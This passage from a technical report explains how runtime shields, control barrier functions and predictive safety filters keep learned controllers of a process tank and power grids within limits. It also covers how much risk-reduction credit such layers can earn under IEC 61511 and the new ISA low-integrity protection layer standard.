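Alshiekh and colleagues used two standard learning algorithms to train controllers on a simulated tank, with and without a shield that software built in less than a second. All the controllers found an optimal policy, but the shielded ones did so in significantly less time. In a driving simulation, an unshielded car was still crashing when training ended, while the shielded car never crashed. The lack of violations was expected because the simulations behaved as the models assumed. The shields' short build time and the fact that they did not slow learning are more informative.

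The researchers also prove that their shields interfere as little as possible. A shield blocks a command only if some plant that fits the model could then break the rule no matter what the controller did next. A vague model therefore causes more interference than a precise one. If the maximum inflow in the model were 4 litres per second instead of 2, the valve could not open above 87 litres.

The main difficulty is the number of combinations to check. Ten process variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰, far too many to examine one by one, so engineers have to leave out whatever the safety rule does not depend on.

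Awkward software has also kept the method out of general use, according to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026). The paper presents TempestPy, a Python library that builds shields and connects them to Gymnasium, a standard interface for training environments. TempestPy can solve a worst-case game or use a probabilistic model with a permitted level of risk, such as 5%. It provides automatic models only for a set of small grid-world puzzles, so process engineers would have to write their own. The methods in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) and *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) learn from data and don't need a full model, but they offer only a probability of safety.

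### Limiting how fast the plant approaches a limit

Levels, temperatures and pressures vary continuously, and control engineers have a method that does not require dividing them into a finite number of states. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed it with cars in mind. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. In the simplest version, the filter allows a command only if

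dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. Far from the edge, h is large and may fall quickly. Close to the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge not at all. If h starts at h₀, it is still at least h₀e^(−γt) after time t. That is always more than zero, so the plant never reaches the edge.

The barrier certificate in the microgrid Simplex design described what one particular fallback could do. A control barrier function only requires that at least one available command meets the condition in every safe state. At each step, the filter looks for the permitted command u closest to the learned controller's command u_L:

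minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

If u_L meets the condition, the solution is u_L. When the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the problem is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

For the process tank from the earlier sections, let h = 9.5 − level, in metres. If we ignore the valve's delay for now, the command directly sets how fast the level rises, up to 0.2 m/min, and h falls at the same rate. With γ = 0.5 per minute, the filter allows the level to rise by at most 0.5h metres per minute.

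| Level (m) | h (m) | 0.5h (m/min) | Effect on a request for full inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| 9.1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Filter starts to bind |
| 9.3 | 0.2 | 0.10 | Half the requested inflow |
| 9.4 | 0.1 | 0.05 | A quarter of the requested inflow |
| 9.5 | 0 | 0 | No inflow |

With a single linear condition, the optimisation has an exact formula, which *CBF-RL* (2025) uses as a shortcut during training. On the tank, the filter takes the smaller of the requested rate and 0.5h. Even if a controller constantly requested full inflow, the level would take 1.4 minutes to rise from 9.1 m to 9.3 m and another 1.4 minutes to reach 9.4 m, but would never reach 9.5 m.

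The constant γ determines how early the filter intervenes. It would start to slow the inflow at 7.5 m with γ = 0.1, but only at 9.4 m with γ = 2. In *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues (2025) designed a filter that has a single setting of this kind, for use in industrial systems. They note that earlier filters that relied on a precomputed safe set typically did nothing until the plant reached the set's boundary.

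A real valve takes time to move. The command changes the valve's position, the position determines the flow, and the flow changes the level. Engineers handle such a chain with a high-order control barrier function, which applies the condition in stages, one for each link. The chains can be long. In the grid models in *Power System CBFs* (Albustami, Taha and Johnson, 2026), a command reaches the voltage it is meant to correct through four or five links.

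### Keeping a backup plan ready

For a plant with many interacting variables, finding a suitable barrier function h may be the hardest part. According to *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), control barrier functions are generally difficult to construct for nonlinear systems and tend to cover only part of the true safe set. A predictive safety filter needs only a small safe set to begin with, because it plans a route back to that set at every step.

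Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set out the method. At each step, the filter looks for a sequence of commands u₀, u₁, …, u_(N−1) that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u₀ − u_L‖

subject to x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i), every planned state and command within its limits, and x_N in the terminal set

The model f predicts the states x₁ to x_N from the current state x₀. The terminal set is a small region where engineers already have a controller that can keep the plant safe indefinitely, for example around a steady operating point. If a safe plan can begin with u_L, the filter passes u_L on unchanged. Otherwise it changes the command as little as possible. The filter sends only the first command of the plan, then plans again from the new state.

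When the filter finds no new plan, it continues with the previous one, which still leads to the terminal set, where the simple controller takes over. The plant therefore always has a safe plan to follow, provided it had one at the start.

In the tank example, the filter accounts for the valve delay by planning ahead. The terminal set contains every state with the valve shut and the level no higher than 9.5 m. Suppose the level is rising at 0.1 m/min and the learned controller commands the same rate. Continuing for six seconds adds 0.01 m and then closing the valve adds 0.15 m, so the filter passes the command at levels up to 9.34 m. Above that, it starts to close the valve.

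Black-Box Simplex also stores a safe sequence, but its monitor can only accept or reject what the two controllers propose, while a predictive filter searches for the nearest acceptable command. Slow reactors are as difficult for the filter as for Simplex designs. If cooling takes three hours, a filter with one-minute steps has to plan 180 steps ahead.

### Safe under every policy

The central claim for filters is that they keep the plant within its specified limits, whatever sequence of commands the learned controller sends. The claim holds if the plant starts in the safe set, the plant behaves as the model allows, the measurements are correct, and the actuators carry out the filter's commands.

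As with Simplex, the proof does not depend on the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues write that a shield depends on the inputs and outputs it monitors, the abstract model and the safety rule. The proof therefore holds even against an attacker who knows exactly how the filter works, as long as the attacker cannot alter it. It also covers disturbances if engineers can bound them and design for the worst case. With a statistical model, such as the one Wabersich and Zeilinger learned from data, safety holds with a chosen probability.

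No test of a policy can establish as much. If engineers run 3,000 independent simulations without a violation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one run in a thousand would go wrong. This bound applies only to the policy they tested, in situations like the ones they simulated. If one input pattern in a billion sets off a hidden trigger, a million random tests have about one chance in a thousand of finding it. The microgrid network also looked good in normal runs, and its weaknesses showed only when the researchers searched for them.

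*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) tests a filter on deliberately unsafe controllers. With the filter, these controllers were safe about as often as the corresponding safe ones. The barrier function was learned from data and had no full proof, so the result shows only that filtering can remove most of the difference in safety between a good policy and a bad one.

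As with Simplex, the claim covers only the hazards that engineers have specified, so a hostile policy could still waste steam. Any of the four conditions could also fail, and an attacker would look for the weakest one.

### Tests on grids and homes

Most of the experimental numbers come from power systems. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested a shield on Grid2Op, a power grid simulator. The shield simulated each proposed action one step ahead and rejected it if a line would exceed its thermal limit. In this test, it improved both safety and performance. Over 30 runs of up to 200 steps each, the learned controller kept the grid running for an average of 187.6 steps with the shield and 164.3 without it. The shield also lowered the average peak load on the busiest line from 92% to 89% of its limit and raised the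 reward by about a third.

With random actions behind the shield, the grid ran for only 102.1 steps on average, which does not support Malik's description of safety in this design as independent of the quality of the policy. The grid probably failed so early because the shield looked only one step ahead. An action can be harmless for one step and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Only a winning region, a barrier function or a full backup plan rules such states out.

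*Contingency-constrained economic dispatch with safe reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a safety layer that came much closer to the guarantee. The layer had to keep enough energy in storage, including enough for islanding, which is when a local grid loses its connection to the main one. With the full layer, the largest shortfall in any simulated case was 0.00000006, probably a rounding error, compared with 0.67 for the baseline controller.

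Even in simulation, a proof may cover much less than the tests. Albustami and colleagues tested their filter on two standard model grids with demand increases of up to 20%, but their computed proof that the grid stays within its limits covers an increase of only 2%. In severe disturbances, the generators may not have enough control range to meet every condition at once, and the filter then allows a violation and tries to keep it small. On the larger grid, the filter supervised the voltage at only seven of ten generators because some voltages were outside the permitted band before any disturbance.

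Another problem is that one central filter for a large system would need measurements from everywhere in it. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese (2026), in *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters*, derive an ideal filter for inverters, the electronics that connect equipment such as solar panels to the grid, but judge it impractical for this reason. Their alternative runs separately at each inverter and uses only local estimates of the grid's frequency and its rate of change. It does not guarantee that the frequency stays within its limits, but they prove a bound on how far its result can stray from the ideal filter's, which gives an estimate of the possible violation. A plant with many connected units might have to accept a similar compromise.

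The results on physical equipment were more mixed. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) built four replicas of a home's electrical installation, with real batteries and solar panels. They trained a learned controller directly on this equipment, behind a safety layer that replaced infeasible commands with the nearest feasible ones. The controller exceeded the grid connection limit by 593.9 watt-hours, compared with 27.1 for a decision-tree controller. They conclude that the layer makes training on real equipment safe if the formula for the limits is accurate, but that the method "remains error-prone". They still found the layer beneficial for every controller they investigated. This kind of evidence is more relevant to a process plant because it includes the measurement and modelling errors that the proofs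 assume away.

### The price in performance and computing time

The barrier filter does not slow filling of the tank if the target level is below 9.1 m. If operators want the tank nearly full, raising the level from 9.1 m to 9.45 m takes at least 4.2 minutes with the filter, compared with 1.75 minutes at full inflow. How much the filter slows the plant therefore depends on how close to its limits the plant is most profitable.

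Experiments show the same variation. Malik's shield raised the reward, while the learned barrier functions changed the task cost by different amounts for different controllers. In the replica homes, the learned controller's energy bill was 25.5% higher than those of the other methods, which were within 0.6% of each other. But that controller was still in training, so the difference cannot be attributed to the filter alone.

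Looking further ahead usually reduces the loss. In *Predictive control barrier functions for piecewise affine systems with non-smooth constraints* (2025), a filter that used predictions was less cautious than a standard barrier filter. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) presents a filter that adjusts its allowance for uncertainty as it plans, so it can confirm that more states are safe and intervene less.

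An ordinary barrier filter picks the smallest correction now, even if that makes larger corrections necessary later. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) adds a learned estimate of how much future correction each choice will require. The barrier conditions stay fixed, so safety does not depend on the estimate, though a wrong estimate may make the plant run less efficiently.

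The evidence on the lasting effects of training behind a filter is mixed. In the energy storage study, the controller trained with the full safety layer had a largest shortfall of 0.40 when run without the islanding safeguard, still better than the baseline's 0.67. The pendulum policies in the Neural Simplex work, by contrast, came to depend on the corrections. Alshiekh and colleagues advise keeping the shield in place after training, since the final policy may still choose unsafe actions.

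The computing time depends mainly on how much of the work engineers can do in advance. A synthesised shield only looks up the current state in a table. A barrier filter solves one small problem per step, which took less than 5 milliseconds with the learned barrier functions. A predictive filter computes an entire plan. *Approximate Predictive Control Barrier Functions using Neural Networks* (2022) lists times between 73 and 197 milliseconds for an exact filter of this type, and a neural network that imitated it was 58 times faster on average. However, Wabersich and colleagues warn that the formal guarantee belongs to the exact calculation, so a fast approximation loses part of a filter's appeal. There is little reason to accept that loss in a plant like the tank, which needs a decision only every six seconds, about thirty times the 197 milliseconds of the slowest exact calculation. The energy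 storage layer needed at most 0.23 seconds for decisions a minute apart.

The optimisation may also have no solution. If the tank had a minimum level as well and the outflow exceeded the largest possible inflow, no valve position could keep the level from falling below that minimum. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check for such conflicts in advance when the plant's equations are linear. Under suitable conditions, it also replaces the optimisation with an exact formula and proves that a permitted command will continue to exist. Engineers would need another way to check the many chemical processes that are strongly nonlinear. Predictive filters can also have no solution if the plant drifts slightly from the model. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021)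 adds a recovery calculation that always has a solution and steers the plant back to where the filter works.

### When a filter blocks all progress

A common objection to filters is that they may keep the plant safe by preventing it from doing anything useful. A plant that never starts up, for example, stays within its limits. The proofs so far cover only what computer scientists call safety, which means that nothing bad ever happens, and not liveness, which means that something good eventually does.

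The objection is sound. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses how these filters can create unwanted resting points, endless loops and unbounded trajectories. For example, a resting point can arise when a vehicle's destination lies directly behind an obstacle. The learned controller steers straight ahead, and the filter substitutes the nearest safe command, which is to go straight ahead more slowly. Turning would get the vehicle to its destination but would change the command more, so the vehicle creeps up to the obstacle and stops. In a plant, a filter could similarly hold a column just short of the conditions it needs to finish starting up.

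The game method already provides part of the answer. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield always leaves at least one allowed action, and that learning algorithms that normally converge to an optimal policy still do so with the shield in place. But the only allowed action might be to keep the valve closed, which could leave the agent unable to make progress. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) extends the rule so that the shield also keeps the agent out of dead ends, the states from which it could no longer reach its goal.

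This keeps the goal within reach, but no filter of this kind can make a hostile policy pursue it. A policy that requests a closed valve at every step never breaks the tank's high-level rule, so the filter has nothing to correct. A person or another controller has to detect that production has stopped and take over, which is possible because the plant is not in a dead end. Engineers could automate part of this with a timer that alerts the operator, or switches to a Simplex fallback, when the plant has made no progress for a set time.

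The practical risk with an erroneous policy is that operators may turn off the filter if it repeatedly stalls production. The F-16's designers faced the same risk with pilots.

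## The functional safety case: a shield is control equipment and earns limited credit

Functional safety engineers judge a shield by how much it lowers the risk reduction the SIS must provide. A layer's credit in a LOPA is the risk reduction engineers may count for it. If a shield has a credit of 10, the plant can install a SIF that is ten times as likely to fail on demand. If that credit was too high, the plant lacks protection it would otherwise have installed.

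Under IEC 61511, credit for risk reduction depends on the whole function from sensor to valve, on what it shares with other equipment and on how well the plant looks after it. A shield gets no extra credit for elegant mathematics. Unless the owner builds and manages the shield to the rules for an SIS, it counts as control equipment and can earn a risk reduction factor of at most 10.

### What a protection layer needs

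Refineries already have something much like a shield. A fired heater warms liquid in tubes that run through a firebox, and if the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The SIS can shut off the fuel, but restarting means purging the firebox and relighting the burners, which takes a long time and may spoil the product. In many plants, the BPCS therefore acts first, turning the burners down to a minimum flame until the flow returns.

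Ed Marszal, who runs the consultancy Kenexis and has worked on the American version of the standard since 1994, considers this "minimum fire" function the archetypal protection layer in the BPCS. He thinks plants should take credit for it because it makes the heater safer, but only if it meets the same conditions as any other layer. It must be specific to the hazard, independent of the cause and of the other layers, testable, auditable, and secure against tampering. It must also come under management of change, the formal review a plant carries out before anyone alters equipment.

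*Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, British guidance that followed the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot, applies similar conditions to tanks that might overflow. A layer has to detect the danger, decide what to do and act in time, without help from any other layer. A high-level alarm with its own sensor is not a complete layer, because someone still has to respond and close a valve.

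By this test, shield software is only part of a layer, the logic between the sensor and the valve. On the tank, the complete layer consists of the level transmitter (the sensor and the electronics that send its reading), the logic that switches at 9.18 m and a valve that closes within 1.5 minutes. Its specific task is to prevent an overflow. "Keeping the plant in the safe set" is too broad a task for a LOPA. A filter that monitors twenty limits might earn credit against overflow but none against overheating if it cannot control the heat supply.

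The guidance also describes software that helps but is not a protection layer, such as programs that detect a stuck gauge or an unscheduled movement of liquid. Engineers may count these programs towards the reliability of normal control. A plant could treat its shield the same way and argue that the learned controller and shield together fail less often than the controller alone, but IEC 61511 limits that argument too.

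### The floor under control failures

Clause 8.2.2 limits how reliable engineers may assume control equipment to be. When a failure of the BPCS could start an accident, they must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. That is 0.088 failures a year, or one in about 11 years. Most companies round it to 0.1 a year.

The figure comes from the SIL bands. For functions that work continuously, SIL 1 covers dangerous failure rates from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The official guidance to the first edition, which India adopted as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2008), explains that claiming a rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for a control loop would mean claiming a SIL for equipment not built to one.

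Engineers complain in LOPA meetings that the number in this clause is pessimistic, and Kenexis agrees. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have about ten dangerous failures a year, which is more than most plants see. Kenexis still recommends keeping the number, because hardware failure is only part of the problem. An operator can usually switch a loop to manual without a formal review, and the loop will then not respond to a process upset.

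The fuel storage guidance gives a similar reason: small changes to a control system may not get the scrutiny that changes to an SIS do. It does not let a plant assume a rate below the floor, even if the plant's own records look better. But the rate can be worse than the floor, so the plant should justify the figure it uses, preferably with its own operating data.

That condition is demanding for a learned controller. To show with 95% confidence that the controller fails dangerously no more than 0.1 times a year, a plant would need about 30 years of operation without a dangerous failure. The announced record at Yokkaichi was almost one year. A plant could collect the evidence in a year from thirty identical units, but retraining produces a different policy, whose record arguably starts again from zero. Using 0.1 is therefore generous for a learned controller, though cautious for an ordinary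 PID loop.

### The ceiling on credit

Clause 9.3.2 of the 2016 edition limits the risk reduction from a BPCS protection layer to a factor of 10 (a PFD of 0.1). The first edition, reprinted in India as *IS/IEC 61511-1* (2003), required a factor below 10. To claim more than 10, the owner has to design the layer to IEC 61511 and, since the 2016 edition, also manage it to that standard, as Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) points out.

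A layer does not automatically get a factor of 10. Under the official guidance, engineers should justify the figure with a reliability analysis or performance data, and consider how the plant configures, modifies and maintains the system. If the valve sticks on one demand in five, the layer's factor cannot be more than 5, even if the clause permits more.

Moving the shield to its own computer does not raise the limit of 10 on its credit. ISA, the International Society of Automation, publishes the American version of IEC 61511. It explains that the standard uses "BPCS protection layer" for instrumented layers that owners do not intend to build to the SIS rules, including layers outside the plant's main control system. The limit therefore applies to a shield on a separate chip, like the one in S3A. Separate hardware can still strengthen the case for giving the shield the full 10.

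### How many layers, and how separate

Under the next clause, 9.3.4, engineers may count at most one such layer for one accident sequence if the BPCS caused the demand, and at most two if something else did.

On the fired heater, the flow control loop might fail and cut off the liquid. The BPCS could then alert an operator to hot tubes and also turn the burners down to minimum fire. The plant may take credit for the operator's response or for minimum fire, but not both. It could take credit for both if the failure were instead in a pump with a manual switch in the field. Kenexis adds that minimum fire would probably earn no credit after a control loop failure, because it usually relies on the same flow sensor as the loop.

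For a learned controller, the stricter limit usually applies. According to the fuel storage guidance, the BPCS includes everything that carries out normal control, so a learned controller is part of it even when it runs on its own server. A shield that guards against the learned controller therefore uses the only available credit. If the plant already uses that credit for an operator who responds to a BPCS alarm, adding a shield does not change the calculation, although it may well make the tank safer.

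Kenexis bases the limit of two credits, rather than three, on fault tree analysis, which traces how combinations of component failures lead to an accident. Suppose two layers share only a processor, which fails on 0.2% of demands, while the rest of each layer fails on 8%. Both layers fail together on about 0.08² + 0.002 = 0.0084 of demands, a risk reduction of roughly 119, which supports two credits of 10 each. With a third such layer on the same processor, all three fail together on about 0.0025 of demands. That is a risk reduction of about 400, far short of the 1,000 that three credits would imply.

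This reasoning is about a shared processor, but the clause does not exempt a shield that has its own. On ISA's reading of the term, a stand-alone shield is still a BPCS layer. According to the fuel storage guidance, some companies are stricter than the standard and give no credit to any BPCS layer when the BPCS caused the problem, because the necessary independence is so difficult to demonstrate.

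Clause 9.3.5 requires each layer to be separate enough from the cause, and from any other BPCS layer, for its claimed risk reduction to hold. The notes to the clause suggest checking components such as processors, input and output modules, field devices, networks, engineering tools and bypass facilities. As a rule of thumb, Kenexis recommends separate sensors, input cards, output cards and valves, with only the processor shared. The example in the older official guidance also gives the second function its own controller.

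The notes also rule out hot standby, in which a second controller waits to take over from the first. Many control systems have one, and vendors describe it as redundancy. The two controllers share a backplane (the board that connects their modules), the same firmware and the mechanism that transfers control. The standby takes over only when diagnostics detect a fault in the first controller, so it doesn't respond if the first controller sends a wrong output without a detectable fault. In a safety controller, by contrast, redundant processors all run the logic continuously and compare results before an output goes to the valve.

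A Simplex switch resembles a hot standby but lacks the second weakness, because its monitor can reject a harmful command even from a computer that is working perfectly. Whether it has the first weakness depends on where engineers install the fallback. If they put it in the standby half of a redundant pair that runs the learned controller, the fallback and the learned controller share everything that disqualifies a standby.

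### The calculation for the tank

Suppose the tank's control fails dangerously 0.1 times a year and the owner tolerates an overflow 0.0002 times a year, or once in 5,000 years. The protection then has to reduce the risk by a factor of

0.1 ÷ 0.0002 = 500

Without credit for the shield, the SIF has to provide the whole risk reduction factor of 500. Its PFD can then be at most 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. With a credit of 10 for the shield, the SIF has to provide only 500 ÷ 10 = 50, so a PFD of 0.02 is enough, which is in the SIL 1 band. The owner might then be able to do without a duplicate instrument or test the SIF less often.

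This calculation treats "control fails" as one event. The British guidance recommends splitting the failure into its causes before giving credit to a layer that shares equipment with the control system. In its example of a separator vessel, the level sensor can read low, the controller can send the wrong output, or the valve can fail in the wrong position. Under the guidance, a layer gets no credit if it depends on the component that has already failed.

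The same three causes apply to the tank. If the transmitter reads low, a shield that uses the same transmitter gets the same low reading and lets the inflow continue. If the control valve sticks open, the shield can command it to close, but the valve won't move. A shield that shares the transmitter and valve can help only when both work and the policy sends a bad command.

The next table uses an invented split of the 0.1 failures. Most are in the transmitter and valve, which is usual in control systems, according to the guidance. The columns show how many demands a year would reach the SIF with different shields, each with a credit of 10 against the failures it can handle.

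| Cause | No shield | Shared transmitter and valve | Own transmitter, shared valve | Own transmitter and valve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitter reads low | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Policy sends a bad command | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Valve sticks open | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.004 |
| Total per year | 0.10 | 0.082 | 0.046 | 0.010 |
| Factor the SIF must provide | 500 | 410 | 230 | 50 |
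| Required grade | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 2 | SIL 1 |

The shield from the earlier sections has no valve of its own. If it also shares the learned controller's transmitter, it lowers the required risk reduction factor only from 500 to 410, so the SIF still needs SIL 2. To earn the full factor of 10 against all three causes, the shield needs a second transmitter and another valve. It can't share either with the SIS, because a fault in a shared device would disable the shield and the SIF together. Improving the SIF may be cheaper than buying and installing this extra equipment.

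The shield's value depends heavily on this split, and nobody has good data on it for learned controllers. Suppose the policy sends a dangerous command 0.5 times a year instead of 0.02. Without a shield, there are 0.58 demands a year, and the SIF must provide a risk reduction factor of 2,900, which is in the SIL 3 band. A shield using the shared transmitter and valve cuts demands to 0.04 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.13 a year and the required factor to 650, in the SIL 2 band. The shield that was almost worthless in the previous case now lowers the required SIL by one level. But the required factor is still slightly higher than the 500 needed with an ordinary control loop at the assumed rate of 0.1 demands a year.

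### When the shield works too often

A credit of 10 also assumes that the shield rarely has to act. IEC 61511 sets the limit at one demand a year. Above that rate, engineers have to assess the function by how often it fails instead of by its PFD.

An action filter could easily cross that line. Suppose a policy would push the tank past 9.5 m every week without the filter. If the filter fails, the SIF will face a demand within about a week. The SIF then faces demands about as often as the filter fails, and clause 8.2.2 does not let engineers assume a failure rate better than about 0.1 a year, so the SIF needs a factor of 500 again. The filter is in effect part of the control loop, and engineers cannot count it as a separate layer.

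The pendulum policies that came to depend on corrections during training show how this might happen. The fuel storage guidance describes a similar effect in people, where an operator who knows that a colleague will check the work may take less care over it. An engineer who wants credit for a filter therefore has to know how often the level would have reached the SIS limit without it. Counting every small correction would overstate this frequency, since many of the corrected commands would have done no harm.

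### What the new standard asks of a credited shield

For decades, layers with a credit of 10 or less had no consensus standard of their own. Companies counted on them in hazard studies, but while some tested and documented them carefully, others treated them as ordinary control functions. In Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, Angela Summers, who co-chaired the committee that wrote the new standard, described accidents in which the function that failed was an interlock somebody had bypassed or managed badly.

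The standard, ANSI/ISA-84.91.03-2025, came out in late 2025 and calls these functions low-integrity protection layers. SIS-TECH's *A New Standard*, the page for a course Summers teaches, explains that the committee chose the term because people confuse "BPCS" with the control system itself. The catalogue entry for ISA's *Establish Functional Safety Requirements for Low Integrity Protection Layers* (2025) sets out what an owner must do throughout the life of such a layer.

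The owner first has to identify the layer and write down what it does, including its sensors, logic, valves, setpoints, response time and tests. For the tank's Simplex switch, this would take a page or two and include the switching level of 9.18 m, the closing time of 1.5 minutes and the condition for handing control back. A predictive filter is harder to specify because it has no single setpoint, but its owner could list plant states and the required response to each. A Simplex design that enlarges its safe set while the plant is running is even harder to specify, since its setpoints change without anyone revising the document.

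Testing has to cover the complete layer. A technician might feed a simulated reading of 9.18 m into the transmitter's input, have the learned controller request full inflow and time how long the valve takes to close. Engineers can use a proof's assumptions to decide what to test. If wear had lengthened the valve's closing time from 1.5 to 2 minutes, the level could rise by 0.4 m after the fallback acts at 9.2 m, reaching 9.6 m and triggering the SIS. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but this tank would no longer meet its assumptions.

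Bypasses need a policy and records of how often they happen and how long they last, especially for filters that hold up production. A shield that is off for 36 days a year is unavailable about 10% of the time, which alone uses up a PFD budget of 0.1, even if it never fails while on. The specification also has to cover compensating measures, which on the tank might mean returning to ordinary PID control whenever the shield is off.

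Functional safety engineers and runtime-assurance researchers view retraining the policy differently. For the researchers, it leaves the proof of the shield intact. For change control, the ISA standard requires a new safety assessment after any modification to the protection layer, and the policy is arguably not part of that layer. But IEC 61511 also requires plants to identify changes that affect what they need from the SIS, and Primatech gives a redesign of the BPCS as an example. A retrained policy might send dangerous commands more often, which would raise the initiating event frequency in the LOPA. Engineers therefore have to check the LOPA calculation again, even though the proof still holds.

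ISA also expects owners to investigate failures and track how often a layer activates. It leaves cybersecurity to a separate series of standards. IEC 61511 still sets the size of the credit, so an owner who does everything in the new standard can claim a risk reduction factor of no more than 10.

Compliance with the standard is voluntary, and regulators rarely check for it in advance. The committee members expect it to matter after an accident, when investigators ask what good practice was at the time and whether the company had something equivalent. The SIS-TECH page describes the standard as enforceable under process safety management regulations. A company that takes credit for a shield would therefore be unwise to treat compliance as optional.

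### Whether the ceiling ignores proof

Runtime-assurance researchers can reply that a shield's proof covers every possible command, while a quickly programmed interlock may never have had a careful review, yet IEC 61511 allows both a risk reduction factor of 10. If the shield's logic cannot choose the wrong action, they can ask why engineers should assume that the layer fails on one demand in ten.

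Proving the software correct earns limited credit partly because software causes only a minority of the layer's failures. Suppose the transmitter fails on 3% of demands, the valve on 4%, and the computer and its software on 2%. The layer then fails on about 9% of demands, a risk reduction factor of about 11. If a proof and a perfect computer eliminated the entire 2%, the factor would rise to about 14. A proof does not prevent transmitter or valve failures, so its effect on the factor is small unless the owner also improves the field equipment.

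The proof applies only to the version of the shield that the researchers verified, and if change control is weak, the plant may be running a different one. Someone might load an older version of the software after a repair, or adjust a limit during a difficult start-up and forget to change it back. The official guidance therefore ties any credit for the BPCS to access security and change management as well as to reliability data. A failure in equipment that the shield shares with the learned controller can also disable both at once, and a proof that assumes correct measurements does not account for that failure.

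IEC 61511 also limits the credit a verified SIS can earn, though the limit is much higher than for a shield. Under the official guidance, engineers may not claim a PFD below 10⁻⁵ for a SIF, even if a calculation of random hardware failures gives one. This rule is based on the presumption that design mistakes and shared causes of failure will limit the real performance.

The researchers are right that the limit is crude. It stays the same even when a whole class of software faults is removed, and a well-tested shield with its own transmitter, computer and valve could justify a credit of more than 10. But a proof alone is a weak reason to raise the limit. An owner who can also show good hardware, testing and change control can apply for more credit by building the shield to IEC 61511, which makes it a candidate for a SIF.

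### Whether anyone has ruled on shields

It is unclear whether any standards body or regulator has ruled specifically on shields in process plants. The BPCS clauses of IEC 61511 classify equipment by its function and how the owner manages it, so engineers can classify a shield without a special rule.

The closest match in general functional safety is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report. Its scope includes using safety functions without AI to keep AI-controlled equipment safe, which fairly describes a Simplex switch with a conventional fallback. The report offers guidance but sets no requirements, so an owner cannot use it to justify exceeding the limit of 10.

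The report's scope treats AI inside a safety function as a separate case. A shield that contains a neural network, such as a fast approximation of a predictive filter, would fall under that case. Commenting on the report in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, the safety engineer Ladkin (2024) says that how to verify machine-learning components in safety-critical applications is an open question. An owner who wants credit for a shield therefore has good reason to keep such components out of it.

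## What a shield would need to count as a safety instrumented function

An owner who wants a risk reduction credit of more than 10 for a shield has to build, test and maintain it as part of an SIS. This could be worthwhile on the tank, where the protection has to reduce the risk by a factor of 500. If the shield were a SIF with a factor of 50, in the SIL 1 band, and were independent of the existing high-level function, that function would need a factor of only 10.

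### What the owner has to supply

A shield would first need a safety requirements specification, the document that engineers design and test the function against. Lundteigen's *Functional Safety and IEC 61508* reproduces the list of contents from clause 10.3 of IEC 61511, which has nearly thirty entries. For the tank's shield, the entries would include the safe state (inlet shut), the trip point (9.18 m), the response time (1.5 minutes), the expected demand rate and how the function resets after it has acted. Two other entries are awkward for shields. The owner has to set a maximum rate of spurious trips, which here means interventions the tank did not need, and identify process states that are safe separately but create a hazard when they occur together.

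The shield then needs its own transmitter and valve. The inlet pipe would have three valves in series, one each for the learned controller, the shield and the existing SIF.

The logic solver is the computer between the transmitter and the valve that decides when to act. Plants normally buy one that an outside body has certified to IEC 61508, and the certification comes with conditions. Rockwell Automation's *SIL Requirements*, from the manual for one such controller, permits SIL 2 or SIL 3 operation only with a safety signature. This code identifies the exact safety program in the controller, and without it the controller is suitable only for development work.

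Hardware fault tolerance is the number of device faults a function can survive and still work. With a tolerance of 1, for example, a second valve can still stop the flow if the first one sticks. According to Rockwell Automation, IEC 61511 requires a tolerance of 1 for a high-demand SIL 2 function, meaning one that faces more than one demand a year. An action filter that has to correct the learned controller every week would be in this group, so at SIL 2 it would need duplicate transmitters and valves.

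The SIS route does solve one problem for such a filter. As control equipment, the filter could not be credited with a dangerous failure rate much below 0.1 a year, so the SIF behind it still had to reduce risk by a factor of 500. At SIL 1, the filter's rate could be as low as 0.01 a year, and the SIF would need a factor of only 0.01 ÷ 0.0002 = 50.

Proof tests look for faults that normal operation hides, such as a valve that has seized in the open position. If hidden dangerous faults arise at a rate λ and technicians test at intervals of T, the average PFD of a simple function is roughly

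PFD ≈ λT ÷ 2

With λ = 0.04 per year and a yearly test, the PFD is 0.02 and the factor is 50. If the plant tests every two years, the factor falls to 25.

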